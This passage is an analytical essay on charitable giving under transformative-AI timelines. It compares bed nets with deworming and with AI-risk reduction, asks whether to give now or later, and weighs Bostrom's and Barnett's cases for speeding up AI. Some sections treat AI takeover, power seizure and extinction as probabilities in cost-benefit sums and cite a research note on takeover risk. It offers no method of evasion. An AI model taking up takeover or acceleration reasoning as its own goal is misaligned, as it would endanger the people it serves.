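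Real programmes can provide both kinds of benefit. Preventing malaria in early childhood may also raise adult income, and GiveWell estimates that this accounts for about 25–40% of the benefit of nets. AI affects that part in the same way as the income benefits of deworming. If AI multiplies the value of averting a death by 7.2, as in the main example at a 20% risk, the total value of a net rises only by a factor of about 4.3 to 5.4. At an 80% risk, it rises by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

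Nardo also wrongly lists Helen Keller International with programmes that mainly improve welfare. GiveWell recommends the charity's vitamin A programme largely because it prevents children from dying, so the argument should favour that programme too.

GiveWell has moved slightly in the other direction, for reasons unrelated to AI. In a podcast recorded in June 2025, GiveWell's Julie Faller said it would accept income programmes that look as good as its health programmes when income is given twice its standard weight. She said people she respected often suggested that GiveWell might be undervaluing income. A donor can agree with her and still take AI into account by choosing income programmes that help quickly over ones whose benefits arrive in 20 years.

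### What funders did in 2026

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 nearly doubles the total it had committed to them over the previous decade. The funder gave three reasons for spending faster, in order of importance.

The most important reason is that it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, both from Good Ventures, the foundation that provides the money, and from others. It wants to save lives while it can still do so cheaply, and to help charities grow enough to use the larger sums later. Transformative AI is a "secondary factor", because the richer world it could create might need less help. The last reason is that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend quickly.

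The reason based on AI concerns the need for donations rather than how long the people saved will live. Coefficient Giving also says that its leaders "do not have the same timelines" and that the implications for its health work are "more nuanced".

It also lowered its standard for new grants, so a health programme now qualifies if it saves a year of healthy life for $100 or less, up from about $50. At $5,000 per death averted, saving the child in the main example costs $83 per ordinary life-year, so the programme would pass. If AI threatened everyone's life and brought no better medicine, a 20% risk of catastrophe would raise the cost to exactly $100, and the programme would fail at any higher risk. If the main example's chance of 1,000 extra years is included, the programme would pass at any risk below about 92%. The survival argument could therefore change which grants such a funder makes,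 as well as how it ranks them.

GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) doesn't mention AI. It attributes GiveWell's growth to bigger grants, cuts in foreign aid, a lower standard for funding and a larger research team, which has gone from 38 people to 79 in two years. Like Coefficient Giving, GiveWell expects substantial new philanthropic money and wants charities and health systems to be ready for it.

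Coefficient Giving's request for proposals on AI and global health comes closer to the argument. Mousa, a programme officer, announced it in June and invited applications until 21 August. The request covers research on how to weigh health against income, so a researcher could use a grant to study whether saved children might live much longer. But Coefficient Giving doesn't raise that possibility, and it leaves extinction-level outcomes to a separate fund. An estimate that included longer lives but left out extinction would overstate the value of saving lives.

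None of these funders uses the survival argument to justify its grants. This may be because the argument depends on a guess about lifespans, and GiveWell can already justify nets without it. AI may also seem irrelevant to the daily work of delivering nets. In a discussion titled *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, someone working for the Against Malaria Foundation wrote that timelines "don't matter" in their job of making net distributions more efficient and transparent. That may be right for their job, but timelines may still matter when a funder decides how much to give to nets instead of deworming.

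### Giving now or later

Both extreme outcomes favour giving soon. If AI kills everyone, unspent money is useless, and if AI ends poverty, people will no longer need it. A donor who can earn 5% a year by investing gains from waiting a year only if the chance of either outcome that year is below about 5%. If the chance is 16%, as the Metaculus median implies, waiting would lose about 12% of the money's expected value. This overstates the loss, because general AI would probably not end poverty as soon as it arrived.

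Waiting would be better in some outcomes between the extremes. If AI replaced most workers, owners of capital might earn high returns while billions of people lost their wages. A donor who had invested would then have more money to give, and people might need it more. Coefficient Giving's worry that AI could close off poor countries' usual routes to growth is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

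The possibility of very long lives adds little to the case for hurrying. In the main example, saving a five-year-old two years from now is worth 428 life-years, compared with 430 today, because both children would live to see the transition. Donors need to spend the money while it can still prevent deaths, so they could wait a year or two for a better programme if the transition were almost certainly ten years away, but not if it might come next year.

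The supply of good programmes matters too. GiveWell lowered its funding standard this year from eight times its benchmark to six, so the last dollar it spends may do about 25% less good than before. If the standard were going to return to eight next year, waiting would be worthwhile even with a 16% chance of losing the opportunity. But GiveWell and Coefficient Giving both expect more money, which would push the standard lower. Coefficient Giving calls its own increase a "one-off surge" and admits that the expected money depends on very volatile assets and may never arrive.

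A donation made today may also take years to save anyone. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes 92 million nets that will reach people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 to 2029. GiveWell thinks half of them would not be distributed without the grant. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, a commentary on the grant, distinguishes between money GiveWell has not yet committed, money committed for later delivery and money already in use. These differences matter little to someone who expects the transition in the 2040s, but someone who expects it in 2028 should ask when the programme will next deliver nets or medicines and whether their donation will pay for them.

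## Comparing lives saved now with reducing the risk from AI

Someone who thinks that people alive today could live for centuries has a strong reason both to save a child from malaria and to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone. A donor who can pay for only one needs to know how much risk reduction is worth as much as saving one life.

### One chance in a million

About eight billion people are alive, so lowering the probability that AI kills everyone by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many people with bed nets would cost $40 million, at $5,000 per death averted. If every life counts the same, reducing the risk is the better purchase if it costs less than $40 million per one-in-a-million reduction, or $400 billion per percentage point. A $5,000 donation would have to lower the risk by about one in eight billion to do as much good as saving one child.

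In the main example, a person lives an average of 525 years after a transition without catastrophe. If all 8 billion people alive were like the five-year-old, lowering the risk of catastrophe by one in a million would add 8,000 × 525, or 4.2 million, life-years. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, spending $40 million on nets would give 8,000 children an average of 430 years each, or about 3.4 million life-years in total.

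A larger L therefore raises both totals, but the saved children live those years only if no catastrophe happens. The table shows how much a donor would have to spend on nets to do as much good as lowering the risk by one in a million.

| How long people live and how the years count | 20% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lifespans, equal years | $40 million | $100 million |
| Main example, equal years | $49 million | $183 million |
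| Main example, logarithm of lifetime welfare | $34 million | $68 million |
| Main example, 3% yearly discount | $34 million | $67 million |

At a 20% risk, the choice between these rules has little effect here, though it greatly changed the value of saving a child. The figure with equal years never exceeds $50 million ($40 million divided by the 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe), however long people might live. The prospect of 1,000-year lives isn't a reason to choose nets over AI safety, because preventing a catastrophe protects the same long lives for everybody.

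The case for reducing the risk from AI, rather than saving lives now, is clearer if the risk is high. If it is 80%, most children saved now would die in the transition, but lowering the risk by one in a million would still save 8,000 people.

Most people are older than the child, and some will die before the transition. If Bostrom's average person replaces the child in the main example, the figure is $38 million at the lower risk and $141 million at the higher one. Unequal access to medicine has a larger effect on the figure. If the child has only a 10% chance of getting life extension and the average person has a 50% chance, the figure at the lower risk rises to about $129 million.

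Two other corrections favour nets. If AI takeover would kill about half of humanity, as Ryan Greenblatt guesses, then lowering the probability of takeover by one in a million saves 4,000 lives rather than 8,000. And a safety measure that only postpones a catastrophe by five years gives each person at most five more years of life.

All of these figures count only people alive now. An impersonal view also counts the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing, which could make reducing the risk from AI worth vastly more without adding comparable value to bed nets.

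### What a reduction in risk costs

Nobody has a reliable figure for what it costs to lower the risk. In one discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, participants offered guesses about the cost of reducing the risk of extinction from all causes, not just AI. Dividing each guess by the number of present lives it would save in expectation gives a price that a donor can compare with $5,000:

| Guess | Cost per present life saved |
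|---|---|
| $100 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points | $12,500 |
| $10 billion lowers it by 0.1 points | $1,250 |
| The next $10 billion lowers it by 1 point | $125 |

On the first guess, nets are 2.5 times as good as risk reduction, but on the last, risk reduction is 40 times as good as nets. The person who proposed the first figure only assumed it for the sake of argument. The last figure is an upper limit, and it relied partly on the work of someone who had thought about the question for a few hours. That person believed that reducing catastrophic risks was probably better than global health work even for people alive today, but by so little that new evidence could easily reverse the ranking.

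The participant who made the third guess expected later spending to achieve much less. If philanthropists are going to spend $100 billion on these risks whatever one donor does, an extra donation pays for the last and least useful projects.

These guesses are much weaker evidence than GiveWell has for nets. Researchers can compare deaths in villages with and without nets, but they can't compare many worlds with and without a safety grant, so even if no catastrophe happens, nobody will know whether a particular grant helped.

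Money may also be hard to use well if AI arrives soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, argues that if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, the main shortage will probably be skilled people rather than funding, because there will be little time to train researchers or start organisations. It therefore suggests that people who can already do the work should focus on short timelines, while funders may achieve more if AI research is automated around 2035. By then, donors might also be able to pay for AI systems to do safety research under human control.

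Forethought multiplies the reduction in takeover risk by the value of a future without takeover. It estimates that this future would be 30–50% more valuable on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, mainly because a slower transition makes it less likely that a few people seize power. A project would therefore need to reduce the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much on the 2027 timeline as on the 2035 one to do the same amount of good. These estimates depend on guesses about politics as well as technology, and Forethought says it is not very confident in them.

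Safety spending could also do harm. In a forum discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one participant points out that even a pause won through careful, democratic lobbying could be a serious mistake, because it might block AI that would never have become dangerous and would have helped medical research. Safety research could also help companies build powerful AI sooner. Suppose a grant has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is a fifth of that of a grant certain to lower the risk by one in a million, so it would be worth the same as $8 million spent on nets instead of $40 million.

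### Wagner's objection

In a comment on Tristan Cook's *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, Jackson Wagner raised the most direct objection to responding to AI by buying quick benefits. Wagner thought a funder who became convinced that world-changing AI was about to arrive should try to prepare for it or influence it, and wrote that putting all the money into short-lived welfare improvements instead "almost seems like parody".

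Wagner allowed two exceptions but thought both were weak. A funder might support health programmes to build the reputation of effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, so that the movement could do more about AI later. Or the funder might think AI was a huge problem that nobody could do anything about.

Thomas Kwa replied that many people think about AI and global health separately, or doubt that AI safety is tractable. Cook agreed, and said present-day causes were worthwhile in their own right, but that some programmes looked less exciting if most of their benefits would come after AGI.

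The reply about tractability is a good one if the donor has looked into how much more money would reduce the risk. At $5,000 per death averted, nets are the better choice if an extra $40 million would lower the risk by less than about one in a million. A donor can believe the effect would be that small and still think the risk is 50%. But considering nets and AI risk separately is not a reason to choose nets, especially for a donor whose case for nets already depends on a forecast about AI.

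Another reason to prefer health programmes is that they are much more likely to achieve something. A donor who spends $40 million on bed nets can be confident of averting thousands of deaths, whereas a grant that lowers the risk from AI by one in a million will almost certainly make no difference. This resembles the worry about tiny chances of enormous benefits, except that ten thousand such grants would together lower the risk by a percentage point, so each could be a small part of an effort with a real chance of success. The worry is stronger when the one-in-a-million figure is a guess, because the true effect might be a thousand times smaller.

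Moral uncertainty can also justify some spending on health. A donor who is unsure how to weigh measured benefits against speculative ones could divide the money between them. Wagner discussed this option in February 2025, in the thread *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, and said an even split seemed better than an all-or-nothing choice, but still frustrating. Wagner also explained that the earlier comment was aimed at very large funders, and that anyone giving to effective health charities was doing something admirable.

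Wagner also suggested looking for projects between the two extremes, such as speeding up clinical trials, easing international tensions over AI, or getting new medicines to poor countries quickly. Getting medicines to poor countries quickly would raise a, the access chance in the formula. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, each percentage point added to the child's chance of getting 1,000 more years is worth 7.6 life-years. Adding one point for 100 million children would be worth as much as averting about 1.8 million deaths, which would cost almost $9 billion with nets. No one knows what such a project would cost either, but it would directly address the unequal access that makes the argument for saving poor children less certain.

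Wagner thought that if catastrophe were almost certain and nothing could prevent it, ordinary charities would again be a good option, though cash would then do more good than nets.

### Whether AI makes other work useless

Some people go further than Wagner and argue that short timelines make almost all other charitable work pointless. Researchers at Rethink Priorities examined three versions of this claim.

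The researchers argue that charities' work is still worth funding now, even if AI will soon solve the problems they work on, because several years of benefits matter and someone still has to make any solution practical, pay for it and deliver it. Good HIV treatments already exist, yet political decisions in the United States have cut off much of the support for delivering them. The researchers cite an estimate that this kind of political failure will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. Malaria is one of the easier problems for AI, since no powerful industry would use AI to defend the disease, but a cure in 2035 would come too late for children who die of malaria before then.

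The pessimistic version is that nothing else matters if AI kills everyone. Rethink Priorities' researchers compare this to nuclear war, which would also wipe out the results of most charitable work, though few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing it. They grant that AI may be much more dangerous. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over a century at one in 1,000 for nuclear weapons and one in ten for AI. But with a 10% risk, other work keeps its value in the other 90% of futures.

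The third version is that AI will change the world so unpredictably that donors should save their money and wait. One answer is that a cause loses people and knowledge it will need later if work on it pauses. Another is that unpredictability also counts against much current work on AI. A simpler answer for bed nets is that children whom a donor could have saved will die during the wait.

The researchers also doubt that the whole future depends on one event that must go either very well or very badly. They note that in 1951 Bertrand Russell expected the century to end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy still mattered after nuclear weapons were invented. Someone who finds this comparison persuasive should give more weight to the ordinary 60 years in the estimate for the child.

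These answers show that AI doesn't make other work useless. Commenters objected that this was the wrong question, because work on AI might still do far more good. The researchers agreed that they had not tried to compare the two, which they considered too large a project for one article. One commenter added that projects that look good when AI is ignored rarely look much better once it is included. Saving children's lives may be an exception, but the objection still stands, because the long lives that raise the estimated value of bed nets also raise the value of preventing catastrophe.

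### The case for hastening AI

If AI could end ageing, every year of delay might mean tens of millions more deaths. Some people conclude that the best way to save lives is to build such AI sooner. Bostrom compares the choice to that of someone with a fatal heart condition, who might die during surgery but will certainly die without it.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. It uses his usual figures of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

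(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The calculation uses the break-even formula and assumes no wait before the transition and guaranteed access to life extension. The child's break-even risk of 90% is lower because the child has more ordinary years to lose and only a 50% chance of getting the medicine.

The 97% threshold falls quickly under less generous assumptions. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that survivors live another 60 instead of 1,400, the threshold is 33%. With Bostrom's death rates and a 3% yearly discount, it is about 44%. If each year after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold for a 20-year gain rises from 33% to 67%.

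People could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom models this by assuming the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. If it falls by a tenth each year, the best wait before launching is about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. A 3% discount lengthens these waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years. He thinks safety research would progress fastest once people had the actual system to study, so in many versions of the model the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

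One of Bostrom's simplifications strongly favours haste. To give the average person 40 remaining years, he assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, or about 200 million. But he also reports that about 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population. Most people are not close to death, so fewer would die during a wait of a few years than he assumes. Replacing 2.5% with 0.8% changes the best wait in the first example from eight months to roughly ten years.

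### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than years of good life. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit also expected people to use the surgery comparison as a vague argument for speed, even though Bostrom says that no policy follows from his models. Bostrom replied that concern for relatives can also favor speed, since people with elderly parents might want AI sooner. He doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account of ethics, but thinks it could be part of a better one.

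Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought that Bostrom gave this view far too much weight. He argued that if every past generation had accepted large risks of extinction for a small chance of immortality, humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another commenter showed that a little concern for later generations can greatly lengthen the best wait. In the case where people who think only of themselves should wait eight months, those who would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the future safer should wait 11 years. They could still expect to live another 1,008 years, rather than 1,120.

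The arithmetic also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people. A commenter pointed out that it would therefore justify killing 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the threshold shows when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that killing people deliberately may be worse than allowing a technology to develop.

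Several readers asked why AI should be the only way to live longer. One, quetzal_rainbow, suggested cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it fails, the people who tried it are no worse off than if they had died without it, and everyone else is still alive. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would make it better to wait longer for AI, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that longevity research has been slow. He never estimates the chance that medicine could greatly extend life without superintelligence, though in his model such medicine could make much longer delays worthwhile.

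### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, wants AI to develop faster for the sake of people alive today. Barnett doesn't consider human extinction acceptable, but thinks that if AI killed everyone, the loss would be mainly the deaths of eight billion people, because AI systems might go on to build a civilisation of their own. Barnett therefore weighs those deaths against the lives that faster medical progress could save, and gives little weight to effects on the distant future because nobody can predict them.

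On this view, a one-year delay is clearly worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, because that would prevent 800 million expected deaths, compared with the 62 million people who die in a year. A ten-year delay that lowers the risk by one point is not worthwhile, because it would prevent only 80 million expected deaths while about 620 million people died waiting. If AI could prevent all ordinary deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would break even at a reduction of about 0.8 points. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the threshold is about 0.6 points, because people who live to see AI might still die in the catastrophe.

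The disagreement is then about how much a delay would reduce the risk. Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly change it, because technologies such as aircraft and lifts became safer through widespread use rather than through long pauses. Today's AI models have also become better at following instructions as companies released new versions. This is a fair point about faults that people can notice and fix, but it is much less reassuring about a failure that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to correct the design. Learning from use also takes time, as one of Barnett's critics observed, so it is a strange reason to want faster progress.

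A donor who shares Barnett's concern for people alive today has safer options than speeding up AI. Safety research can raise these people's chance of surviving the transition, and ordinary medicine can keep more of them alive until then. Averting 170,000 deaths with bed nets would cost about $850 million. Bringing AI forward by one day might prevent as many deaths, but if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the benefit disappears if hurrying raises that risk by 17 in a million. AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to move quickly, so a donor's money would probably not speed them up much.

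### Why saving the child doesn't mean hastening AI

A donor who pays for a bed net does not change when the transition to transformative AI happens or how dangerous it is, and can still want AI companies to slow down.

The child's own prospects are a reason for caution about bringing the transition forward. With the survival rates given earlier and a 20% risk of catastrophe, moving the transition from 20 years away to ten adds only six life-years to the value of saving the child. Each additional percentage point of risk removes about five life-years, so the earlier date is worse for the child if it raises the risk above about 21.2%.

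Longer possible lifespans don't change this much, because they also increase what the child would lose in a catastrophe. But few 70-year-olds would live another 20 years, so for them the earlier date is better even if it raises the risk from 20% to about 83%. Bostrom expects old, sick and poor people to have the most to gain from an early launch. The child is poor but will very probably live another 20 years, and so can wait for a safer transition.
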